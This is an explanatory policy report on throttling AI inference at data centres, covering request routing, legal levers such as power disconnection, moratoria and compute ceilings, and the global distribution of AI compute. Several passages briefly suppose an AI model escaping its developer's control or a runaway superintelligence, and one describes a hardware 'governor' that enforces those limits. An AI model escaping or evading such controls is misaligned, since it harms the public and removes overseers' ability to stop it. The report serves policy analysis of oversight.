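# Limiting AI inference through data centres: locating compute and the reach of jurisdiction

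## What inference is and how a request reaches a data centre

Inference means running a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a question, a translation or a piece of computer code. It comes after training, in which the model learns from data. Most large-scale inference happens in data centres, buildings that hold thousands of networked computers and the power supply and cooling they need. A data centre is large, fixed in place and dependent on electricity, so a government that wanted less inference could, for instance, restrict its power supply or order its operator to run fewer machines. Throttling means deliberately reducing how much inference can run, without necessarily stopping it. Whether it would work depends on where the machines are, who owns them and how easily requests can go to other machines.

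### Training, inference and tokens

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, divide a model's life into development and deployment. During development, engineers design the model, train it on a very large amount of data and then improve it with further rounds of training that use less computation. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine how an input turns into an output. During deployment, the weights normally stay fixed while the model processes users' requests. One training run takes far more computation than one inference, but a popular model answers a huge number of requests, and Sastry and colleagues judged that inference already used most of the world's AI compute, the processing capacity of chips specialised for AI. They cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made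 up 90 per cent of its workload. That figure predates ChatGPT, and AI companies now also spend heavily on research, so the present share is less certain.

Language models process and generate text in tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes how its Claude models generate each token. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one at random from the most likely tokens, typically those whose probabilities together reach 99 or 99.9 per cent. The software adds the chosen token to the text and the calculation starts again, so a long answer takes many passes through the model. An agent, a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps, may repeat the whole procedure hundreds of times for one instruction.

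Companies count tokens and charge for them. The sample exchange in Anthropic's *Data residency* documentation has 25 input tokens and 150 output tokens. A limit at the data centre restricts the capacity of the chips, which can fall without an equal fall in the number of tokens produced. A company with half its former capacity could switch users to a smaller model that needs less computation per token and produce nearly as much text, though of lower quality.

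### Chips, data centres and their owners

An AI chip is a processor suited to this kind of arithmetic. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Google designs its own, called TPUs, and Amazon has one called Trainium. Anthropic runs Claude on all three. Each Claude model is too large for a single chip, so Anthropic spreads it across tens of chips or more.

Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU launched in 2022. *AI Chip Owners*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, or on 16-bit numbers if they cannot do 8-bit arithmetic. A chip's real output, unlike its peak performance, also depends on memory and on how well the software keeps the chip busy.

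Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, out of roughly 20 million sold. The two figures differ because Epoch assumes that a chip takes three months to go from sale to use. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million. A government with complete control over those three companies would therefore have controlled at most a quarter of the world's AI compute.

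A site's IT power is the electricity its computing equipment draws, excluding cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre's total power draw is roughly twice the rated power of its chips. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so a site with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts.

Most frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, do not own the chips their models run on, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*. xAI was the exception before SpaceX acquired it. The others are tenants, companies that rent capacity in data centres they do not own. Many rent from hyperscalers, the few companies with very large fleets of data centres. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate this market, according to Sastry and colleagues. A cloud provider groups linked data centres in one area into a cloud region and sells capacity there under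 a single name, such as Google's "us-central1". A customer who uses Claude through Google Cloud can send requests to one such region, to a group of regions within the United States or the European Union, or to a global address that forwards each request to wherever in the world capacity is available.

### The path of one request

Suppose an employee of a law firm in Sydney types a question into ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, through the firm's business account. The firm owns the laptop, and an Australian telecommunications company owns the first stretch of cable. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list*, updated in June 2026, names the outside firms that then handle business customers' data and the countries where they do so. Cloudflare, a company that speeds up web traffic, processes the request at its data centre closest to the user, where no AI model runs. For someone in Sydney, that data centre is very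 likely in Australia.

Next, OpenAI's software checks the user's account and decides which group of servers should take the question. This work runs on ordinary processors, very likely rented ones. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* says this work may happen outside the region a customer has chosen.

The question then reaches an AI chip. The chip may belong to Microsoft, which processes data for OpenAI in 23 countries, or to a smaller supplier. Oracle and Google each process data for OpenAI in six countries, the specialist cloud company CoreWeave in five, the chip maker Cerebras in the United States and Canada, and Amazon only in the United States. Together, these suppliers cover 25 countries. Their purpose is listed only as "cloud infrastructure", so sites in some of these countries may store data or route traffic without running models. The chips generate the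 answer token by token, and it travels back through the same chain to Sydney.

The firm has limited control over where its data is stored and processed. OpenAI lets eligible customers store their data in any of ten regions, including Australia, but it guarantees the location of inference in only three: Europe, the United States and the United Arab Emirates. In the Emirates, the guarantee covers only one model, GPT-5.2. The firm's files can therefore be stored in Australia but processed on a chip in another country.

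Anthropic's default is looser still, since it may process commercial traffic in the US, Australia and selected countries in Europe and Asia, though it stores the data in the US. Customers can ask on each request for inference to run only in the US, and they pay 1.1 times the standard price for this on recent models. The reply then includes a field that records where the inference ran, so Anthropic's own systems hold this information for each request.

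Software makes these choices, and it can shift a lot of traffic quickly. In August 2025 a fault at Anthropic sent 0.8 per cent of requests for one model to servers meant for very long documents. A routine change to load balancing, the spreading of requests across servers, then raised the share to 16 per cent in the worst hour. Users noticed worse answers but could not see which servers had produced them. The company's account does not indicate that these requests crossed a border, but routing software can send requests to a server abroad in the same way as to any other.

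Distance does add delay. *It's Time To Learn About Latency* (Brodsky, 2025) puts the speed of light in optical fibre at about 203,000 kilometres per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Engineers round this down to 200,000, as O'Reilly's *High Performance Browser Networking* does, so a signal covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A data centre 1,000 kilometres away adds 10 milliseconds to the round trip, and one 10,000 kilometres away adds 100, not counting detours in the cable or queues at the equipment along it.

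### Why a government might want less inference

One reason to limit inference is to protect employment. If firms replace staff with AI systems faster than people can find other work, the pace depends partly on how much inference the firms can buy, so a cap would give workers and welfare systems time to adjust. A tax on tokens would pursue the same end by raising their price. But a slowed data centre serves fewer tokens to all its users, including hospitals as well as companies automating their call centres.

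An emergency calls for a faster and perhaps total limit on inference. California's SB 53, a 2025 law whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), already covers one kind of emergency, a loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or injury. Developers must report any such event within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A throttle would have to take effect within hours to be of much use in such a case, and under either deadline the state might not yet know of the problem.

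Governments might also throttle inference because an international agreement requires it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them set numerical limits on computation, and three of those four limit processing speed as well as training. Miotti's proposal would require a licence or monitoring above 10¹⁷ operations per second and prohibit anything above 10¹⁹; Aguirre's figures are ten times higher. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so these licensing thresholds correspond to roughly 100 and 1,000 chips. In one of Scher's two proposals, restrictions start at 16 H100s. A limit on speed constrains inference whether or not its drafters intended that, because the same chips are used for training and inference.

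The last purpose is to protect the electricity grid. During a heatwave or after a power station fails, a grid operator may need large consumers to cut their demand for a few hours. The operator does not care what the chips are computing or whether the work moves to a data centre on another grid. Such movement is a serious problem for the other three purposes. For example, a clerk in Lyon can lose her job to a model running in Norway.

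### What existing laws count

Several AI laws use the amount of computation used in training to decide which models need extra scrutiny. Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once the computation "used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, which AGORA's copy of the law shows includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses 10²⁶ operations of training compute as one of its criteria, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* summary. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the EU rule, the British plans and a revoked American executive order, and concluded that "none attaches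 an obligation to inference".

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count some inference towards a model's training compute. If a developer has a model write 100 sample texts, keeps the best ten and trains a new model on them without publishing them, the computation used to generate all 100 counts. Inference that serves customers is excluded. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to ask a provider to recall a model from the market, but a recall applies to one model and does not limit how much inference anyone runs.

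The revoked American order came closer to collecting the information needed to throttle inference. It required companies to report the existence, location and total capacity of computing clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, as Sastry and colleagues describe. It was meant to find clusters that could train very large models, but clusters of that size can serve users just as well.

Critics of training thresholds mainly object that training compute is a poor measure of what a model can do. Letting a model reason for longer, or try a problem many times, improves its results without more training. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that compensates with more compute at inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and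 inference compute, which it describes as an imperfect measure. Such a measure would rank models by capability more accurately, but it would not show how much inference a given building performs in a day, which a regulator would need to know to throttle inference.

### What a limit at the data centre requires

To limit AI inference at a data centre, a government needs five things. It needs a way to slow the site and must know where the site is. It needs some knowledge of the workload, or it will slow weather forecasts and drug research along with chatbots. It needs legal authority over the building, the chips or the company that runs them. It also needs to limit substitution, because routing software will send requests to another data centre if one is slow.

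A little arithmetic shows how these combine. Call coverage *c* the share of the relevant AI compute that the government can both find and lawfully reach. Let *t* be the fraction of inference that the throttle removes at those sites, and let leakage *l* be the share of the removed inference that capacity elsewhere replaces. If inference is spread evenly over the compute, the overall reduction is

*c* × *t* × (1 − *l*).

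If a government reaches 60 per cent of the compute and halves the inference there, and other sites pick up 40 per cent of what it removed, total inference falls by 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 18 per cent. If other sites replace everything the government removed, total inference does not fall, however strict the throttle.

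## Ways a government can slow a data centre

A government can slow a data centre by cutting its electricity, refusing it a permit or grid connection, ordering its operator to run fewer chips, or closing it. Legislators wrote most of these powers for other purposes, such as keeping the grid stable or controlling land use, so a government that wanted less inference would have to repurpose them or pass new law. The method it chooses largely determines *t*, the fraction of inference that stops at the sites the government reaches, and how much other computing stops with it.

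### Cutting the electricity

Opening a circuit breaker can disconnect a data centre from the grid in seconds. Texas Senate Bill 6 (SB 6), signed into law on 20 June 2025, allows the state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), to do this to some data centres during a "firm load shed". This is the stage of a power shortage at which ERCOT has utilities disconnect customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing. The trade publication Utility Dive reports that large, non-critical users on the transmission grid must then accept curtailment, a compulsory cut in their supply. The law firm Butler Snow notes that this duty covers only users who connected after 31 December 2025, so older data centres are exempt however much power they draw.

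SB 6 has other provisions for large users. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it defines these as sites with a demand of 75 megawatts or more, which is enough for about 54,000 H100s at the power needs given earlier. Such users can join a voluntary scheme to reduce their demand when a utility asks. A new data centre beside an existing power plant must have a "kill switch" that ERCOT controls. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* uses the same phrase for ERCOT's general power to disconnect large users remotely.

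These measures don't necessarily stop the chips from running. The law firm McGuireWoods says ERCOT can tell large users with backup generation to reduce their load or run their own generators. Before the bill passed, GovTech reported that its sponsor, Representative Ken King, wanted large users to be able to run entirely on backup power during a shortage. A data centre that did so would relieve the grid and go on answering requests. Diesel backup usually has enough fuel for a day or two, but some AI data centres have gas turbines that can run for months.

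SB 6 shows that a state can require large data centres to accept remote disconnection. But Texas can disconnect them under this law only in a grid emergency, so it could not use the law to protect jobs or to contain a dangerous model. A law aimed at inference would need a different trigger and would also have to restrict the site's own generators.

Disconnection also cuts power to everything in the building, which may include servers holding a hospital's patient records as well as AI chips. A partial cut does less damage because the operator can choose what to switch off, but the operator may well stop research or training before it stops serving paying customers. The operator can also lower the power limit on each chip, which usually reduces performance by a smaller percentage than it reduces power use. A 30 per cent cut in power could therefore reduce inference by much less than 30 per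 cent.

### Refusing permits and grid connections

Local governments control land use, environmental agencies issue air and water permits, and utilities and their regulators decide who connects to the grid. Any of these bodies can delay a new data centre using fairly ordinary powers, and many in the United States are now doing so.

On 14 July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed an executive order imposing a one-year pause on new data-centre projects that need more than 50 megawatts, while officials study their effects on the grid, water, air quality and climate goals. It was the first statewide moratorium in the country, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). Long and Webb (2026), in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, report fears among AI advocates that other Democrats will follow. Some New York lawmakers want stricter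 rules for data centres, and a bill containing them was on its way to Hochul in early December, according to Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*.

Other states have been slower. Maine's legislature approved a moratorium earlier in 2026, but the governor vetoed it. By July, legislators in 14 states had introduced bills to restrict new data centres. Cities and counties have done more. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found in August that most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. Some act before any developer has proposed a project (Data Center Watch, *Briefing 09/24/2026*, 2026). Cleveland's council has approved a pause on new standalone data centres.

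Attitudes have changed quickly. About 32 per cent of an earlier set of 308 American data-centre bills dealt with introducing or increasing incentives for developers, compared with 11 per cent of 473 bills in the 2026 sessions (Bernard 2026, *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*).

Governments outside the United States have also paused approvals for data centres. Singapore stopped approving new ones from 2019 to 2022, and the Netherlands halted most permits for hyperscale sites for nine months in 2022. Both later allowed construction again under tighter conditions.

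All these measures stop new capacity but leave existing capacity running, so nobody loses a service when a moratorium begins and total inference does not fall. The effect comes when the blocked data centres would have opened, often a year or more later. It can still be large because the stock of chips is growing fast. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, a November 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Li estimates that compute grew 2.6 times in a year. If every country froze its compute for a year in which it would otherwise have grown at that rate, the world would end the year with 38 per cent of the compute it would have had.

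Users would notice such a freeze mainly through prices. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens from a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while rough indicators of demand grow about tenfold. It forecasts a shortage even without a moratorium. In a shortage, customers who can pay more keep using the best models, while everyday users move to smaller ones.

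Officials can influence a great deal of future capacity through grid connections. In October 2025 large users seeking to connect in Texas had requested 205 gigawatts, up from 56 a year earlier, and data centres accounted for 70 per cent of it (Brown, Gerbas and Irvin, 2025). That would power roughly 100 million H100s, about five times all the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Much of this capacity will never be built. A single data centre can appear in the queue several times, so SB 6 makes applicants disclose whether they are considering similar projects elsewhere in Texas that might replace the one under study.

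The rules also leave gaps. A data centre with about 36,000 H100s can stay below New York's 50-megawatt threshold, and a developer might build several of these unless officials count them together. A company that generates its own power may not need a grid connection. A ban on new construction does not stop owners of existing buildings from replacing old chips with faster ones. A developer refused in New York can apply in another state.

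### Ordering the operator to run fewer chips

An order to switch off a given share of a data centre's AI chips would be more selective, because websites, databases and payment systems run mostly on ordinary processors and could continue. Weather forecasting and drug research that use AI chips would still need an exemption.

Operators can carry out such an order quickly. They already move work between machines for maintenance, and in August 2025 Google agreed with two American utilities to reduce some of its machine-learning work when electricity is short. Removing servers from use without dropping requests might take minutes or hours. If a tenant controls its own servers, the building's owner may have to ask the tenant to act or cut power to the tenant's racks.

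The legal power is harder to find, and none of the rules in Ansari's review places an obligation on inference. The revoked American executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply, to make companies report their large clusters. Ordering a company to turn machines off goes much further than requiring a report, and a president who tried it under existing law could expect a challenge in court. A legislature that wanted this power would probably have to create it, along with a way to check compliance, because a data centre with half its chips off looks much the same from outside.

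The government would also have to decide which quantity the order limits. A limit on the number of chips favours operators who buy the fastest chips, and a limit on electricity favours operators with the most efficient ones. Several proposals would limit operations per second instead.

### A ceiling on operations per second

The physicist Anthony Aguirre has proposed one of the more detailed ceilings on compute. Governments would prohibit any AI system that uses more than 10²⁰ operations per second to produce its outputs, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, or more than 10²⁷ operations in training. The computation of any system above 10¹⁸ operations per second would have to be reported.

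Aguirre would enforce the ceiling partly through the chips. A networked cluster capable of more than 10¹⁸ operations per second would need regular permission from a remote "governor", which would receive data on its activity. Without permission, the cluster would stop. He argues that existing chips have the hardware features for a first version, though he expects a robust version to require changes in later generations of chips.

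Aguirre's ceiling is meant to prevent a runaway superintelligence, so it limits the speed of each system. Aguirre calculates that speed by dividing the computation behind one output by the time since the previous output. For a single model running steadily, the result is roughly the speed of the cluster it runs on. A company could therefore run many separate systems, each just below the ceiling. The 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025 would fill about 160 clusters of 100,000, all of which could be legal. To reduce total inference, a government would need a quota for each site or for the whole country.

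Even a site quota in operations per second would not limit tokens in proportion, because generating text also depends on how fast a chip can move data in and out of its memory. Epoch AI's article on the compute crunch has a simple model of this. It considers a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters that anyone can download. The rack serves a batch of *B* users at once, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. In milliseconds, the times needed for a batch are roughly:

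- arithmetic: 1.5*B*
- memory traffic: 869 + 0.5*B*

The constant 869 is there because the rack must read all the model's weights again for each new token, no matter how many users share that read. Arithmetic and memory traffic can overlap, so the slower of the two determines the speed.

With 435 users, arithmetic takes about 650 milliseconds and memory traffic about 1,090. If a regulator halves the permitted operations per second, arithmetic takes about 1,300 milliseconds and becomes the bottleneck, so the rack's output falls by about 17 per cent. With 900 users, arithmetic was already the bottleneck, and the same order halves the output. These are ideal times, which Epoch AI then corrects for losses in real systems, but they show that a regulator could not infer the fall in tokens from the fall in operations alone.

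### Closing or seizing the site

Closing a data centre stops all the inference there, along with everything else it runs. In April 2009 the FBI seized the servers of Core IP Networks, a hosting company in Dallas, during a fraud investigation. The company's chief executive said about 50 businesses lost access to their email and data. Most of them had nothing to do with the case. A large cloud data centre would have far more customers, and only some would have copies of their data in another region.

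Police with a warrant can occupy a building within hours, but a warrant requires a suspected crime, and running a popular chatbot is not a crime. Emergency law gives some governments broader powers. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations to requisition or confiscate property, but only if there is a serious threat to human welfare, the environment or national security. A model that had escaped its developer's control might qualify, but a gradual loss of office jobs almost certainly would not. Each set of regulations lapses after 30 days.

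American presidents have less freedom. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it. Congress could authorise the seizure of data centres, but the Constitution would require the government to pay compensation if it took them for public use. The largest sites hold tens of billions of dollars of chips, so compensation could be very expensive.

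In 2021 China ordered the closure of its Bitcoin mines, which were data centres full of chips specialised for one calculation. China had hosted about half of the world's Bitcoin mining, and most of it stopped within a few months. The mines served no hospitals or banks, so closing them was much simpler than closing a cloud data centre would be. Many owners shipped their machines abroad, and others later resumed mining in secret.

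Closing a data centre has an advantage over an order to the operator in an emergency lasting days, because officials on the premises can see that the machines are off. Closure is poorly suited to a policy meant to last years, because the chips lose value while idle, the owner has a strong reason to sue, and the government cannot easily adjust the amount of inference.

### How long a fixed cut lasts

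If a government halves a data centre's computing speed and then leaves the limit unchanged, the data centre will recover some of its output as chips, software and models improve.

Li's analysis gives one estimate of the speed of recovery. It found that inference capacity for AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while compute, measured as peak speed on 8-bit numbers, grew by a factor of 2.6. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes the index behind the larger figure as a hardware comparison that includes memory and communication between chips. The ratio of the two figures, about 1.77, therefore reflects newer chips that do more inference per unit of peak speed, rather than better software.

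If output per unit of permitted compute grows by a factor *g* each year, a cut that removes a fraction *t* of the output lasts

ln(1 / (1 − *t*)) / ln *g* years

before output returns to its original level. With *g* = 1.77, a cut of one half lasts about 15 months and a cut of 80 per cent about 34 months. This assumes that the limit is on operations per second, that the operator may replace its chips, and that it does so fast enough to match the improvement Li found in the world's chips as a whole. An operator that had to keep its old chips would gain nothing from this source.

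A data centre that a government has slowed would still gain from software improvements. Nutanix, a software company, cites the analyst Steve McDowell on tests of Nvidia's GB300 systems, in which output per chip on a reasoning benchmark rose by a factor of 2.77 in the six months after the first results. Almost all of the increase came from better software. At that pace, software would make up for a cut of one half in about four months. Software for a new chip tends to improve fastest at the start, though, so a data centre full of older chips should gain less. Epoch AI gives the example of speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. It raises output by a factor of 1.6 to 2 on the same chips, but most large providers probably use it already and would not gain from it again.

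A limit on electricity may weaken fastest of all when the operator replaces its chips. In June 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis published a benchmark of how many coding agents a system can serve per megawatt. It found a large improvement from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, to its successor, Blackwell. Nvidia advertises up to 20 times higher agentic coding performance for the GB300, a Blackwell system, though this is a seller's best case. Even if new chips raised output per megawatt only fourfold, a data centre restricted to half its former power would serve twice as many agents as before.

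Models improve too, so each token can be worth more. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared more than 21,000 posted prices and found that the price for a given model quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. If prices followed the compute required, the effect of halving compute would last about 11 months. But prices also reflect competition and profit margins, and Zhu found that the cost of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models use more tokens for each task. If the aim is to slow the replacement of office workers, the number of tasks matters more than the number of tokens, and the effect might last considerably longer.

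Even after output recovers to its original level, it is only about half what it would have been without the cut, because the data centre would have had the same improvements and twice the compute. The cut therefore helps a government that wants to slow growth, but one that wants to keep inference below a fixed level has to keep lowering the ceiling. At Li's ratio, the ceiling would have to fall by about 43 per cent a year, from 50 per cent of the original speed to 28 per cent after one year and 16 per cent after two. Aguirre's plan provides for this by letting an international agency lower the ceiling as algorithms improve.

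## Which countries host AI compute

A government can slow only the data centres it has authority over, and that authority is surest inside its own borders. If it relies on territorial jurisdiction alone, its coverage (*c* in the earlier formula) cannot exceed the share of the world's AI compute on its soil. By recent estimates, about three-quarters of that compute is in the United States, 10 to 15 per cent is in China, and the rest is in other countries.

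### A census of cloud regions

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, made the first attempt to map rentable GPUs by country. They were interested in enforcement. A state can pass laws about data centres abroad, but it will struggle to enforce them and other states may object. Lehdonvirta told TIME that if the machines are on a state's own territory, "then you can enforce compliance".

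Governments run scientific supercomputers, companies such as Meta run private clusters for their own use, and public clouds rent capacity to anyone who pays. The researchers chose to study public clouds, where much of the work on frontier models took place and where universities and small developers could also rent chips. They covered Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. They used the providers' websites and customer interfaces to list every cloud region open in October 2023 and its country.

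For each region, they recorded whether a customer could rent any of five Nvidia chips. The V100 dated from 2017 and the A100 from 2020, and the H100 was the most powerful chip then on sale for training. The other two, the A800 and H800, were versions of the A100 and H100 that Nvidia had designed to get round American controls on exports to China. The US government soon extended the controls to cover them. Each entry was a yes or a no, so a region with 50 H100s was recorded the same way as one with 50,000.

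The researchers also interviewed ten people between October 2023 and April 2024: five researchers, three employees of hyperscalers and two policy specialists. They used the interviews to check their method and look for explanations. They found the interviewees through their professional networks, so the sample may lean towards people with similar views.

The six providers had 187 cloud regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the five chips. China had 27 of those 101 regions, the United States had 22 and the rest of the world had 52. Most countries had no cloud region.

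China's lead disappears when the chips are separated by type. Nine regions offered H100s, eight of them in the United States and one in the Netherlands. The United States also had 18 of the 48 regions with A100s, twice as many as China, where most regions had only V100s. No region offered A800s or H800s. China may still have had H100s outside its public clouds. One interviewee thought any smuggled chips would go to private clusters, because a public cloud that advertised them could lose its legal supply from Nvidia.

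### Compute North, Compute South and Compute Desert

Lehdonvirta and colleagues sort countries by the best chip available in any of their cloud regions. Countries with at least one region offering A100s or H100s belong to the "Compute North", which comprised the United States, China and 15 others, including Japan, Britain, Germany, Singapore and India. The "Compute South" consists of the 13 countries whose regions offered only V100s, among them Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Switzerland. All other countries are in the "Compute Desert", including nine that had cloud regions but none of the five chips.

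The classes are meant to show what each government could do with its territorial jurisdiction. A Compute North government could require an audit of a model and its data before a local data centre trains it, and so influence systems that people use worldwide. A Compute South government could decide which systems run on local chips but would have little influence on how developers build them. People in the Compute Desert depend on systems that foreign companies train and run abroad. A rich country there could use its diplomatic influence over Compute North countries or pay for its own data centre, but a poor one has few such options.

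The division between North and South matters less for limiting inference than for limiting training. An A100 can serve users as well as train a model, so both groups of governments have jurisdiction over some inference. They need to know how much, and the classes don't show that. A single entry in one provider's price list can also decide a country's class. Italy, Israel and Sweden each had one region with GPUs, and all three are in the North because that region offered A100s. Taiwan also had one region, but it offered V100s, so Taiwan is in the South, even though its factories package nearly all the world's advanced AI chips.

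A government that controls the chips in its country controls local use of a model only if the model has to run nearby. Chile's government could forbid a cloud company to run a particular model on chips in Santiago, but Chileans could still send their questions to the same model in Virginia. An extra tenth of a second in the cable hardly matters when a written answer takes several seconds to generate. A model does have to run nearby if, for example, it powers a voice assistant that must reply at once, or if a law requires hospitals to process the patient data it uses within the country.

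### Why the newest chips were in the United States

Export controls explain why Chinese clouds had no H100s, but not why Brazil and Switzerland had only V100s. Lehdonvirta and colleagues consider two other explanations, which lead to different predictions about how long the concentration will last.

New chips may take time to spread. Nvidia is an American company with its strongest distribution network at home, so its new chips could reach American data centres first and others later. If so, the gap should narrow.

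The other explanation is that an early lead sustains itself. The first large group of companies training big models was in the United States, so the cloud providers built their largest clusters there. Developers elsewhere could send training jobs to those clusters with little loss of performance, so providers had no strong reason to build similar clusters in every country. One interviewee said "there's no point spreading the capacity everywhere". The interviewees said inference was different because delay and the cost of moving data made it worth having some chips near users.

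Data from the following three years fit the second explanation better, at least for the United States, whose share of newly acquired compute has gone up.

### Limits of the census

The researchers wanted to count the GPUs in each region but could not. They report that hyperscalers treat these numbers as highly confidential, and none of the ten interviewees would or could give a figure or name a public source for one. One said the hyperscalers had made themselves look "almost omnipotent" when in some regions only a few customers could rent GPUs at the same time. The interviewees generally agreed that an American region would have more chips of a given type than a region elsewhere, so a true count would probably have shown greater concentration.

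This secrecy is a bigger problem for researchers than for a government dealing with its own territory. A state can make operators report their capacity, as the revoked American order did for large clusters. It usually can't do the same to operators abroad, so it would have to rely on the same kinds of outside estimates as everyone else to judge how much foreign capacity could take over the work it has stopped.

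The census also excluded Google's TPUs and other chips that cloud companies design for themselves. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes just over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute to Nvidia and much of the remainder to Google and Amazon, so a census of Nvidia chips would now miss almost 40 per cent. That share may be growing. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined compute equals that of about 2 million H100s, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments.

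The census also missed private clusters. Lehdonvirta and colleagues mention Meta's plan to invest in 340,000 H100s and A100s, none of which would have appeared in their data. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The census covered three of the five. Finland falls in the Compute Desert because its one cloud region had no GPUs, but it also hosts LUMI, a publicly funded supercomputer with 11,912 AMD GPUs.

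The most serious limit of the October 2023 data is now its age. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li's more recent estimate, which covers a single year, is 2.6-fold. Over three years, these rates would multiply the total by about 36 and 18. The chips running in October 2023 would therefore make up only 3 to 6 per cent of the compute running in October 2026, even if all of them were still in use.

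### Whether older chips still indicate inference

Lehdonvirta and colleagues treated the V100 as a sign of inference because it was too slow to train large models but still fast enough to run them. That was reasonable in 2023, when many commercial AI systems were fairly small, but it no longer works for the leading models.

Under Epoch AI's method, about 16 V100s count as one H100-equivalent. A V100 performs about 125 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and its specialised AI circuits cannot use 8-bit numbers. An H100 performs nearly 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

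Memory is a harder limit. Kimi K2.6, the model in the earlier example of a 72-chip rack, has a trillion parameters, which fill about 500 gigabytes even at four bits each. The larger version of the V100 holds 32 gigabytes, so the weights alone would occupy 16 chips, or two full servers, with almost no room left for users' text. The chips would also have to exchange data between servers for every token. An operator could do this, but would spend much more on electricity per token than a competitor with new hardware. Nvidia has also stopped supporting the V100 in CUDA 13, the 2025 version of its software for programming its chips.

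By January 2026, most of Nvidia's AI revenue came from the B300, a Blackwell-generation chip, and less than a tenth came from the H100, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. These newer systems are especially good at inference, which is why Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown much faster than its peak computing speed. In 2023, operators used new chips for training and old ones for inference. That pattern has therefore partly reversed, and a country with only old chips probably hosts an even smaller share of the world's inference than of its H100-equivalents.

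Old chips are still useful for smaller jobs. A V100 can transcribe speech, translate documents or run a language model with 8 billion parameters, which needs about 16 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter. Such models could well do some of the work of automated call centres, which a government might be worried about. In 2026 a list of regions with V100s shows where this lighter work is possible, but it is a poor guide to where requests to ChatGPT or Claude are processed.

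### Shares of AI compute in 2025 and 2026

Newer datasets measure performance instead of counting regions, and they show a much more uneven distribution across countries. According to Epoch AI, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15 per cent. Germany, Japan and France, which have long been strong in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal shares. Epoch AI's figures come from a list of individual private, government and cloud clusters that it compiled from public information.

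*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which introduced that list, estimates that the list covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. Its authors still believed that the split between countries was broadly representative, though companies and sectors differ in how much they publish. The Federal Reserve (2026) used the same data and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and information about Chinese computing is scarce.

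In October 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate that 72 per cent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. It used customs records to follow AI chips across borders and added the chips China makes for itself. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), the American share rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China had about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them were slower models.

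| Measure | Date | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions with GPUs | October 2023 | 22% | 27% | 51% |
| Cloud regions with H100s | October 2023 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| Performance of known GPU clusters | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
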